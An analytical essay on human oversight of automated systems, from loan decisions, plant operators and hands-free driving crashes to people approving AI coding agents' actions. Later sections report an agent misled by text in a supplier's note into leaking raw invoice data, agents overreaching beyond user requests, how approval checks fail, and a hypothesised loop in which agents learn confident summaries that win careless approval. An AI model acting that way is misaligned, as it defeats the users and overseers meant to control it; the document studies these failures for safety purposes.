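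In The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, Wei You Pan of the database company MongoDB argues for a similar approach to AI agents in banking. He would match human review to the effect on the customer, the money at risk, the uncertainty, and whether the bank can reverse the action. Banks would reconsider which cases must go to a person as agents take on new tasks. Pan cites a McKinsey finding that human oversight made up 70% to 75% of the variable running costs of one kind of customer-service agent. Banks therefore have a strong incentive to give agents more authority quickly. Pan works for a technology supplier and cites no trial of expanding agents' authority in stages, and he acknowledges that the industry still needs evidence on which human checks catch material problems.

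Each stage has to last longer if the bank is worried about rarer errors. If the officer checks 300 randomly chosen decisions and finds no mistakes, the bank can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. The bank needs about 3,000 decisions without a mistake to be equally confident that the rate is below 0.1%. Rare outcomes can require far more cases. In MASAI's planned safety analysis of the first 80,033 women, the increase in detected cancers was not yet statistically significant, according to Sánchez.

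The bank also needs a rule for withdrawing the system's authority, preferably set before anyone depends on the savings. Suppose the system normally gets 5% of its decisions wrong, and the officer checks 200 of them each month. The bank could suspend the system if he finds 17 or more errors in a month. If the error rate stayed at 5%, this would still happen by chance in about one month in 40. If the rate doubled to 10%, the bank would have about a four in five chance of detecting the problem in any given month.

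Because loan outcomes appear late, the bank would have to treat the officer's disagreement as an early warning, even though he is sometimes wrong. A software update could automatically return the system to an earlier stage, much as the certificates Feng and colleagues propose would need renewing when an agent's tools change.

Withdrawing the system's authority works only if people can take over its cases. If the system has been deciding 700 of every 1,000 applications, suspending it more than triples the officers' caseload overnight. The bank could suspend it only for the kinds of loan where its performance has fallen, if the monthly checks include enough loans of each kind to identify them. Otherwise, the bank must keep enough trained officers in reserve to handle all the applications, which offsets some of the savings expected from deferral.

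## Monitoring a system that rarely fails

A loan officer kept in reserve spends most days watching a system that is nearly always right, but has to take over its work at short notice when it fails. People are poor at both tasks, and long spells of watching leave them less able to take over.

### The ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) described this problem in industrial plants and aircraft. She argued that designers may automate a process because they consider the operator unreliable, but still leave the operator the tasks they did not know how to automate. Those tasks usually include watching for faults and stepping in when one occurs.

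Bainbridge, citing Mackworth's 1950 vigilance research, wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot stay effective for more than about half an hour when watching a display on which very little happens. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm can replace continuous watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. The operator may also be unable to judge the computer's decisions, because the company installed it to weigh more factors, more quickly, than a person can.

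Taking over from an automated system demands more skill than ordinary operation, and monitoring doesn't provide the necessary practice. An experienced operator adjusts a process with a few well-timed actions. If he has only watched for a long time, he may overcorrect and make the process swing around its target, and he then can't easily tell whether the fault or his own corrections are causing the swings. He also lacks a current picture of the plant. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it until the process is beyond control.

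Bainbridge knew of one plant where managers had to stay through the night shift because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual control. She also warned that the first automated plants relied on people who had learned by controlling the process themselves, and that later generations would not have their skills. The most successful systems, which rarely need an operator to step in, may therefore need the most spending on training. A bank would find that spending hard to justify in a budget.

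### Out of the loop

Researchers call this reduced ability to take over the out-of-the-loop performance problem. Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied it with a navigation task and an expert system, a program that applies rules drawn from human expertise. After the expert system failed, slower decisions were associated with low situation awareness. They thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing of information. If they are right, a person who looks at everything on the screen can still know less about it than someone who had to act on it. Our loan officer, for example, would remember less about eighty outcomes he had read than about eighty loans he had decided.

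A meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. Few of the experiments reported effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the conditions in each one by degree of automation and by result, then calculated how closely the two rankings matched. Their measure runs from −1 (more automation always goes with a lower result) to 1 (more automation always goes with a higher result).

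| Result | Correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 0.51 |
| Manual performance after it broke down | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | −0.29 |
| Workload that people reported | −0.24 |

More automation helped people while it worked but hurt them when it broke down. The harm was much more consistent (−0.90) in experiments where the extra automation went from analysing information to choosing an action, which for the bank is the step from a score to a recommendation. Onnasch and colleagues advise designers to keep people involved in choosing actions wherever manual recovery matters. However, they found this boundary by searching the data afterwards, and it rests on six experiments, not all of which tested a breakdown. In one of the six, by Manzey and colleagues, automation bias was similar with all three aids. More automation may therefore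 weaken people's ability to take over even where it doesn't make them more likely to follow wrong advice.

Most of the participants were students doing simplified tasks. In a debate about levels of automation, Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that anyone can use such data to predict performance in a complex workplace, where the parts of a system interact in unpredictable ways. The meta-analysis gives good reason to expect a trade-off between routine performance and recovery, but a power company can't use it to predict how large the trade-off will be in its control room.

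The loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009 shows how little time a sudden handover can leave. Ice crystals blocked the airspeed sensors of an Airbus A330 over the Atlantic at night, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilot flying raised the nose until the wings stalled, and the crew never clearly identified the stall, although the airspeed readings recovered within about a minute. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, and all 228 people on board died. The crew had to work out whether the instruments, the aircraft or their own actions were causing what they saw, a difficulty Bainbridge had described. But conflicting warnings and a lack of training for manual flight at high altitude also contributed, so the accident doesn't show the effect of automation alone.

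### The arithmetic of rare faults

Most alarms for a rare condition such as sepsis are false, and the share of false alarms grows as faults become rarer. Suppose one case in 1,000 is faulty, and an alarm catches 95% of faults but also sounds in 1% of normal cases. In 100,000 cases, it sounds for 95 of the 100 faults and for 999 of the 99,900 normal cases. Only about 9% of the 1,094 alarms the operator hears are correct.

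To make half the alarms right, the designer would have to cut the false alarm rate from 1% to less than 0.1% without missing any more faults. Catching more faults would hardly help, because even if the alarm caught all 100, only 9% of alarms would be right.

The opposite problem arises in the 98,906 cases where the alarm stays silent. Five of them are faulty, or about one in 20,000. If the operator checks 50 of these cases a day, he will find a fault about once every 400 working days. Even if the bank tells him to stay alert, his experience will lead him to think the checks are pointless.

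### Drivers who watch the car drive

Many drivers now do this kind of monitoring. In partial driving automation, which the car industry calls Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. Some versions let drivers take their hands off the wheel.

In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) tested how drivers respond when such a car fails to avoid an obstacle. Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) describe the test in more detail in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*. On a track near Gothenburg, 76 people each sat at the wheel of a Volvo that followed another car for 30 minutes at up to 70 km/h. A safety driver in the back seat helped the researchers simulate highly reliable automation. The car ahead then changed lanes, revealing a garbage bag or an inflatable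 car about 60 metres away. The Volvo did not brake or warn the participant, who had about three seconds to steer or brake.

Twenty-one of the 76 drivers (28%) hit the object while looking at it. All 76 had been told to supervise the car continuously and warned that it might not handle objects in its lane, and 60 of them had received classroom training. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road. Requiring some of them to hold the wheel made no difference to the crash rate. Of those who crashed, 95% said they had expected the car to act.

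Crash rates were similar for the bag and the inflatable car, so drivers probably did not hit the bag only because they thought it was harmless. But a test track can make people feel safer than a motorway does. Only drivers who reported high trust in the automation crashed, which suggests that trust delayed their response. However, they reported their trust after the event, and a driver who had just hit something might exaggerate how much he had relied on the car. The experiment also shows only what happens without a warning. A car that warns the driver when it needs help relieves him of some of the watching, but it cannot warn him about an object it has failed to detect.

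The simulator study *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* compared hands-off automation with manual driving. With automation, drivers began their first relevant manoeuvre significantly later and had less time left before a collision. Most manual drivers acted before a hazard became urgent.

The same problem affects professional operators. In March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber employed a backup driver to watch the road, but she had been watching television on her phone, according to *Preface to the Special Issue on Assessment and Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring*. In a presentation on the crash, Stanton (2020) cites police figures that she looked down 204 times over 11.8 miles, for a total of 6 minutes 47 seconds, but notes that the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident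 investigator, had not substantiated them. If the figures are right, each glance lasted two seconds on average. The car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes, so she lost concentration well within Bainbridge's half hour. The NTSB concluded that her distraction caused the crash and that Uber's poor supervision of its operators contributed.

### Two crashes with hands-free driving

The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes two crashes from 2024 involving BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free system. In San Antonio, a Ford travelling at about 75 mph hit a stopped car in the middle lane of a motorway, killing the stopped car's driver. In Philadelphia, another Ford hit two stopped cars at about 72 mph in a roadworks zone with a 45 mph limit, killing both their drivers. Both crashes happened at night, and neither the Ford drivers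 nor the automation braked or steered. In each case, a vehicle ahead of the Ford had just swerved out of the way, much as the lead car had done on the Volvo test track.

The San Antonio driver had been looking at the car's screen, probably at its navigation system. The NTSB attributed his distraction to over-reliance on the automation and found that he had enough time to identify and avoid the hazard. The Philadelphia crash is weaker evidence about automation because the driver was drunk, speeding and probably using her phone.

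Ford replied that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise" (Skores, 2026, *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*). That is consistent with the NTSB's finding that the Fords' collision-avoidance systems probably could not handle a stationary car when approaching it at night at motorway speed. But a driver cannot see those limits. According to Associated Press' *Systems that let drivers take their hands off the wheel*, the NTSB's vice chair complained that manufacturers explain them only in the owner's manual, which many people don't read in full.

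At the same hearing, NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy called these systems "convenience features rather than safety enhancements" and said that drivers who use them are much more likely to look at phones and screens. However, *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes earlier findings as mixed, with only some studies reporting a marked increase in glances away from the road.

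A crash in a car with such a system isn't necessarily a failure of monitoring. In June 2026 a Tesla crashed into a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a woman inside. McClenagan (2026), in *Preliminary NTSB findings*, reports that the driver had overridden the self-driving mode. By that account, the driver stepped in before the crash, so it isn't an example of a person failing to intervene.

### What no single operator can see

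Even an attentive operator sees only his own cases. Sánchez points out that a doctor at the bedside can recognise advice that plainly contradicts a patient's condition, but that hospital staff did not notice in routine use that the Epic Sepsis Model was poorly calibrated. Outside researchers had to compare its alerts with the outcomes of thousands of patients to discover that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases.

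Suppose a doctor treats three patients with sepsis in a month. If the model misses one-third of such cases, there is a 26% chance that it will miss at least two of her three. If it misses two-thirds, the chance is 74%. Two misses in a month are therefore quite possible with either model, and one or none doesn't show that the model is working well. She may not notice the misses, because the model gives no signal when it overlooks a patient. She would have to diagnose the sepsis herself and then check whether there had been an alert.

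A driver's experience is even less informative. He can drive for years without encountering a stopped car in his lane at night, and every uneventful trip gives him more reason to trust the system.

The manufacturer could combine the experience of all its drivers, but only if it finds out about crashes. The NTSB found that Ford's remote data collection did not transmit direct signs of a crash, such as airbag deployment, and that the company learned of crashes late. Other manufacturers reported different numbers of incidents and used different sources of information, so the US regulator's database is probably incomplete. A manufacturer could therefore appear to have a more dangerous system because it collects better data. The NTSB wants the regulator to require automatic crash notification and records of when the automation was on and which alerts it gave.

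### Monitoring the driver

A driver-monitoring system uses a camera to track the driver's eyes and warns the driver when they look away from the road for too long. According to the NTSB, a brief glance at the road reset the warning timer in Ford's system, and the system could not distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone held in the same line of sight.

Suppose the timer allows five seconds. A driver who repeatedly looks at a screen for four seconds and at the road for half a second will never get a warning, although his eyes are off the road 89% of the time. Such a timer would also have missed most of the two-second glances in the police account of the Uber crash. The NTSB recommends that Ford's system add up short distractions over a longer period.

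Better monitoring would probably have helped the San Antonio driver, but it has limits. In the Volvo experiment, the reminders worked as intended, yet more than a quarter of the drivers still hit an object they were looking at. A camera can detect where a driver is looking but not whether he expects the car to brake. Victor and colleagues conclude that designers should either make a car that doesn't rely on the driver or make it unmistakable that the driver has to lead.

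Monitoring might still identify drivers at risk before an emergency. Pipkorn and colleagues cite an analysis of the 30 minutes before the obstacle appeared, which found three warning signs: looking at the road too little, staring at its centre, and responding slowly to reminders. Seventy per cent of those who crashed had looked at the road too little. A car could respond to these signs by ending hands-free driving for the rest of the trip, though somebody would need to test whether that prevents crashes.

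Detecting a sleeping driver should be easier than detecting a complacent one, but a warning alone may not be enough. If the driver doesn't wake up, the car has to stop somewhere safe by itself, and a system that needs a driver to supervise it may not be able to do that. In September 2026, a member of Congress asked the US car safety regulator to act on drivers who misuse Tesla's systems by falling asleep, according to Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026).

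### Keeping the person active

The designer can instead leave part of the work to the person. In the flight experiment reported in *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), a computer found and identified targets while the pilot kept control of the weapon's release. Pilots responded faster to a monitoring task this way than under full automation. The result fits Endsley and Kiris's explanation, but responding quickly to a monitoring task is easier than taking over from a failed system.

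Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator where that was impractical. The bank could likewise give its officer some easy applications to decide without seeing the system's answer. Suppose he gets 5% of easy applications wrong and the system gets 3% wrong, and that, as before, an error costs 1,000 euros and a review 20. Each practice case then costs the bank 0.02 × 1,000 + 20 = 40 euros more than leaving it to the system, or 400 euros a week for ten cases. That may be worth paying if he would otherwise be unable to work when the system goes down.

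Giving the person more to do can also backfire. Bainbridge cites a study by Ephrath in which a computer aid made performance worse, because operators still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer. The officer's ten cases should therefore replace some of his monitoring, since adding them to it would leave him less time to look at the system's decisions.

### Planted test cases and breaks

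Airports use test images to keep baggage screeners alert for weapons they almost never see. Software adds an image of a gun or knife to the X-ray of a real bag, and tells the screener afterwards that the image was a test. The screener gets regular practice and feedback, and the airport can measure performance, which real threats are too rare to allow. If a screener finds 340 of 400 planted images, the airport can estimate that she detects about 85% of such images, give or take 3.5 percentage points.

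A bank could plant wrong recommendations in the same way, and a company could plant unsafe actions among the approval prompts from its AI agents. But Bainbridge warned against artificially raising the computer's failure rate, because the operator will stop trusting the system. If a system is wrong once in 1,000 cases and the bank plants 20 mistakes among every 1,000, the officer sees about 20 times as many errors as the system makes. If he becomes suspicious and overturns even five more correct recommendations per 1,000, he will do more damage than he can prevent, because there is only one real mistake to catch. Telling him immediately which mistakes were planted may limit the harm.

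Planted cases also have to resemble real failures. A screener who learns to spot the software's 200 stock images of guns may miss a gun at an unfamiliar angle. Test designers cannot plant failures that nobody has thought of, and a car manufacturer cannot put a stopped car in front of a driver on a public road to see whether the driver brakes.

Shorter shifts are a more obvious remedy. If attention fades after half an hour, an employer can rotate operators every 30 minutes. But a new operator may need 15 minutes to understand the state of the process before taking over, so the employer must pay for 45 minutes of work per half-hour watch. Rotation therefore suits baggage screening, where each bag can be judged separately, better than a chemical plant, where the operator needs to know what happened in the past hour. It would have done little for the backup driver in Tempe, who was 19 minutes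 into her watch, and it doesn't correct a driver's false belief that the car will brake.

### Monitoring the whole system

Some failures show up only across many cases, so an organisation also needs someone to compare the system's output with what happened. A hospital with 300 sepsis patients a month could identify them from their final diagnoses and count how many the model missed. If the model normally misses 100 and its miss rate doubles, the count will rise to about 200. Chance alone would rarely move the count by more than 16, so the hospital would detect in one month a change that the doctor with three patients could easily overlook. This count is reliable only if the final diagnoses do not depend on the alerts. If doctors test for sepsis mainly when the model warns them, the patients it misses may never be diagnosed and therefore never counted.

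Random checks would add little, because with one fault in 20,000 silent cases, checking 1,000 of them gives only about a 5% chance of finding a fault. The organisation would learn more by tracking outcomes that are likely to follow a fault, such as unpaid loans, complaints or airbag deployments, and reviewing what the system did in each case.

Ford might have learned from statistics that its cars failed to brake for stationary vehicles at night, but statistics could not have helped a driver who had three seconds to react. Bainbridge thought that failures that develop within a few seconds required a reliable automatic response, however much it cost. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she wrote, they should not build the process.

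## Approving the actions of an AI agent

An AI agent can usually stop before an action and wait for permission, which a self-driving car on a motorway can't do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes how vendors use such pauses. OpenAI's Operator asks its user to confirm actions with real-world consequences. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can hand a proposed action to a person, who can change its details before it goes ahead.

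A person approving an agent's action has time to think, unlike the Volvo drivers, who had three seconds to brake. But a coding agent may ask for approval dozens or hundreds of times a day, and people pay less attention as the requests accumulate. Researchers and vendors call this approval fatigue. Perplexity and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, have named it a core weakness of human approval.

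### What the approver sees

Suppose a programmer at the bank asks a coding agent to fix a fault in the loan software. The agent proposes to run the tests, edit a file, install a package, and so on. According to *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Anthropic's coding agent originally asked for approval before every file change and every shell command (a typed instruction to the computer). The programmer could approve the request, refuse it, or tell the agent to stop asking about commands of that type.

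Approval requests often give the user little to judge by. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in current products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a command to run a file called setup.py, which looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the file contains. Among the 290 reports that paper analyses, problems with user review contributed in 105. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt gave them too little information.

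An approver can understand a command and still not know whether it is safe. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that has to reconcile supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to an outside auditor. Misled by text in a supplier's note, the agent copies raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, then asks to send the file to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient, the agent is allowed to send files, and the file has an ordinary name. To see the problem, the approver has to remember the original restriction and know what the agent put in the file several steps earlier.

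Hossain and colleagues tested whether a better prompt would help. Eighty unpaid volunteers each judged 12 requests from a simulated agent, half of which broke the user's restrictions. Twenty volunteers used each of four versions of the prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
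| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, the user's restrictions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with a statement of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

For the invoices, the statement of combined effect showed that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor, but not whether this was allowed. Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The extra benefit of the statement over the log was 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, but the interval ran from a 19.7-point benefit to a 3.8-point harm, so the statement may have been no better than the log. When a violation depended on a chain of steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either version.

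Better prompts also take longer to read. An agent making 200 requests a day would take up about 54 minutes of the programmer's time with the short description and 111 minutes with the fullest version. That would give her a strong reason to skim, which the volunteers did not have because they saw only 12 requests each.

### Testers and an automated check

In August 2026 Anthropic changed the default in Claude Code for individual subscribers and small teams, so that an automated check, rather than the user, reviews the agent's actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment that supports the change. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved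 it. Approving it did no harm, because only the prompt's text had changed.

Testers blocked 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while the automated check blocked 89%. Anthropic also reports how many commands only one of the two caught, so readers can calculate how many both caught and how many both missed.

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
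| Check allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Together, the testers and the check would have caught 943 of the 1,053 commands, only six more than the check alone. The check missed 116 commands, and the testers would have caught about 16 or 17 of those if they had caught them at the same rate as the rest. The commands that the check missed were apparently hard for people too, so these testers would have been a poor backup to it.

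Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fall is consistent with approval fatigue, although some of it could be due to longer sessions attracting different testers. Fatigue can't be the main reason for the low overall rate, because testers approved about 83% of dangerous commands even early in a session. They would therefore still have approved most dangerous commands if sessions had been shorter.

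Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, because it was defending its own product change and reports that business users who adopt the automated check produce about 25% more code contributions. The testers were also working in an environment set up for the study, where a deleted database would not have harmed them. A developer protecting her own company's data would probably be more careful. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, which may have made them more careful than usual. Finally, the comparison covers only dangerous commands. A check that blocked everything would have scored 100%, so the 89% means little without a figure for how often the check blocks safe commands.

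People have been more careful than this in independent experiments. Volunteers in the study by Hossain and colleagues blocked 45% of unsafe requests even with the shortest prompt. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked people without a software background to supervise an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these.

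The difference may be due to how common the bad requests were. They made up half of the requests in one study and more than a third in the other, while Anthropic's testers saw only one dangerous command in a whole session, which is closer to real work. The actions in Yan's experiment were also milder, and whether to approve some of them was a matter of taste. For instance, 88% of people approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, but only 35% approved the permanent deletion of an old timesheet. The 13.6% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often developers catch dangerous commands in their own projects, but in all three experiments people approved many actions they should have refused.

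### Declining care or active monitoring

In real use, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. This doesn't by itself show that they are careless, because if one request in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%. Users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for a whole task, so they evidently read some of what it shows them. But a user may also reject a plan because she prefers another approach, so the two figures don't measure the same kind of vigilance.

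Many users no longer see the riskiest requests. As of June 2026, 5% of active users of the command-line version had allowed every shell command in advance. Another 43% had given standing permission to programs such as Python, which has much the same effect because these programs can run almost any instruction. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

Users also give an agent more freedom as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, and that this rises to more than 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent).

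Users may be getting less careful, like the complacent loan officer, and no longer checking because nothing bad has happened in hundreds of sessions. Anthropic prefers another explanation, that experienced users have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when it goes wrong. New users who review every action seldom need to interrupt, because they can refuse an action before it happens.

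The reasons people give for interrupting help to decide between the two. In Anthropic's data, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. 65% said they intervened when the agent misunderstood the task, but only 34% when it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Experienced users do seem to monitor their agents actively, but mostly for the quality of the work. They also have little chance of interrupting a command that deletes a folder in less than a second.

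Wu and colleagues found that developers who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to approve more requests without close review, and used no more safeguards than other developers. Overall, 64% of the developers often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% did so. Careful code review doesn't protect against a command that exposes a password, because the command may leave no trace in the code.

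Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. Because heavy users might both hear of more problems and approve more requests, Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much people used agents, and the difference remained. The developers reported their own behavior and the sample was not representative, so the results can't show what causes the difference.

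Other explanations fit the usage data too. All Claude Code users started on manual approval, so some of the rise in automatic approval may be people changing a setting they never wanted. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they take on harder tasks. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, adds that repeated approval can reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than trust. Relying more on an agent may also be reasonable if it has improved. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

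Anthropic concludes that regulators should not require people to approve every action, because this would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. The evidence supports that conclusion better than the claim that experienced users oversee their agents well. To test the second claim, researchers would have to plant dangerous actions in the work of experienced users who let the agent run without approving each action, and count how many the users stop in time.

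### Does oversight weaken the overseer?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that overseeing an agent weakens the abilities that oversight requires. A user has to pursue her own goal while judging a fast stream of plans, commands and results. Most are routine, so she relies on quick judgements, such as assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests. Like Bainbridge's plant operators, she also loses practice and awareness, which makes her rely on quick judgements even more.

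Much of the evidence they cite comes from people who use AI rather than people who oversee agents. A programmer who delegates her coding to an agent loses practice whether or not she approves its commands, so the harm may come from delegation rather than oversight. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's study is more relevant, but it happened within a session, and a night's sleep might reverse most of it.

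Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns results for a person to assess, whereas an agent asks a person to authorise actions in a plan that is already running. They add that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. The difference from search engines may make adaptation harder, but it doesn't rule it out. The rise in interruptions among experienced users could be an early sign that people are adapting.

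They also warn that careless approvals could make future agents worse. Developers commonly train language models on human feedback, and often judge agents by how many tasks they complete and how often users disapprove. Suppose an agent can describe a risky database change in a long summary that mentions the danger or in a short, confident one. Alert approvers examine the change and approve it 60% of the time, whichever summary they see. Tired approvers accept the long summary 80% of the time and the short one 98%. If half of all approvers are tired, the short summary wins approval 79% of the time and the long one 70%. Training that rewards approval will favour the short summary, although the change is no safer. The next group of approvers will see more confident summaries and have less reason to look closely.

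This could happen without anyone intending it. It is still a hypothesis, which Mitchell and colleagues call a potential feedback loop. They cite research in which users preferred and trusted models that flattered them, which supports one part of the process, but they cite no experiment on the whole process. A developer could prevent the loop by keeping permission clicks out of training, or by counting an approval as a success only after an independent check confirms that the action was right.

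### Six groups of measures

Mitchell and colleagues sort possible remedies into six groups. Some are for developers who build agents and others for organisations that use them. Few have been tested with people approving an agent's actions.

| Group | Examples | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic friction | Recording a view before seeing the agent's; answering a question before approving | Cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance on advice in one experiment, without improving overall accuracy |
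| Decision design | Reviewing work in batches; limits on what the agent may do alone; automated checks | Experiments with agents, with mixed results |
| Behavioural monitoring | Tracking review times and refusals; planted errors | Airports use planted test images; some of the proposals for agents are new |
| Training and exercises | Regular work without AI; practice in judging AI output | Trials of trained physicians had no untrained group for comparison |
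| Workload and scheduling | Breaks, rotation and shifts | Laboratory research on attention, which did not involve AI agents |
| Role design | Choosing approvers who know the work and don't profit from approval | A reasoned proposal without an experiment |

Behavioural monitoring could help a company detect when its approvers have stopped reading requests. If a programmer spends 20 seconds on each request in the morning and two seconds in the afternoon, but approves the same share, she has probably stopped checking. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance and that an employer could use the records to judge staff. People can also learn to satisfy the measure without reading the requests, for example by waiting 20 seconds before they click.

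Role design is the measure with the least direct evidence, but it addresses a clear conflict of interest. The programmer who approves the agent's commands is usually the person who wants the task finished. A colleague without a deadline would have less reason to approve a command without checking it, but she would also know less about the task, and the company would have to pay for her time.

### Plans, permissions, undo and automated checks

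The proposals with the most evidence about agents belong to decision design. They reduce the number of approval requests so that people can give more attention to the rest.

A person can review a plan before the agent starts, or a batch of finished work before it takes effect. This replaces many decisions with one and shows related actions together. In an experiment with 48 people, *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that confirming an agent's work at intermediate points cut the time to complete a task by 13.5%, and 81% of participants preferred it. These results don't show how many dangerous actions people catch. The 39% rejection rate in Claude Code suggests that people engage with plans, but a plan only describes what the agent intends to do. The agent with the invoices could have had a good plan to send the auditor a summary. A reviewer who opened the finished file would have seen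 the raw rows.

Batches of actions can be hard to review. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 55% of developers had difficulty reviewing large changes across several files. An interface that makes review easier can also mislead people. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) presents three user studies of how to show an agent's steps. Hossain and colleagues report that a design from this work helped people find errors faster but also raised their false confidence.

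Narrow permissions let people make some decisions before an agent asks for approval. The bank could let its coding agent edit the loan software but not access customer accounts, so the agent would never have to ask about them. Yan tested whether ordinary users can set such limits. Some participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. The share of overreach they blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than among people who were asked to approve each action.

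The rules failed mainly because people avoided committing themselves. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and then approved 67% of the overreaching actions they were asked about, compared with 40% among people who were asked to approve each action. Perhaps writing the rules made them feel protected. Yan assigned some of the later participants to this group without randomisation, so the groups may also have differed from the start. The 16 "never" rules worked as intended and stopped 31 actions. An organisation that sets firm limits for its staff might therefore do better than Yan's participants, though it will have to adjust those limits whenever the agent needs something new.

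Making actions reversible reduces the harm from wrong approvals, but not their number. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends that agents prefer drafts, trial runs, recycle bins and staged execution wherever the task permits. The programmer could then approve a deletion and restore the file the next day. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that permission prompts should show whether the user can undo an action, since two deletions may look alike when only one file has a backup. A company that adopts these recommendations would have to test how often its staff notice a mistake while they can still undo it.

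Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automated check that reads every action but involves a person only when necessary. Edits inside the project and actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead at once. For everything else, a language model looks at the user's messages and the agent's commands. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, so a persuasive one can't affect its decision. A fast first stage flags doubtful actions, and a slower second stage reconsiders them. If the check blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the agent has to stop and ask the user.

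In Anthropic's tests of an early version, the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. When the check missed a case, it had usually detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. For example, a request to tidy up some code is not permission to overwrite its history. Anthropic says the check may be worse than carefully reviewing every action, for people who already do so.

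Data from real use also give the check some support. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. But a model graded the harm, and the difference may partly reflect which users chose each mode and for what work. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, accepts that the check is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but points out that it would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands in the August experiment.

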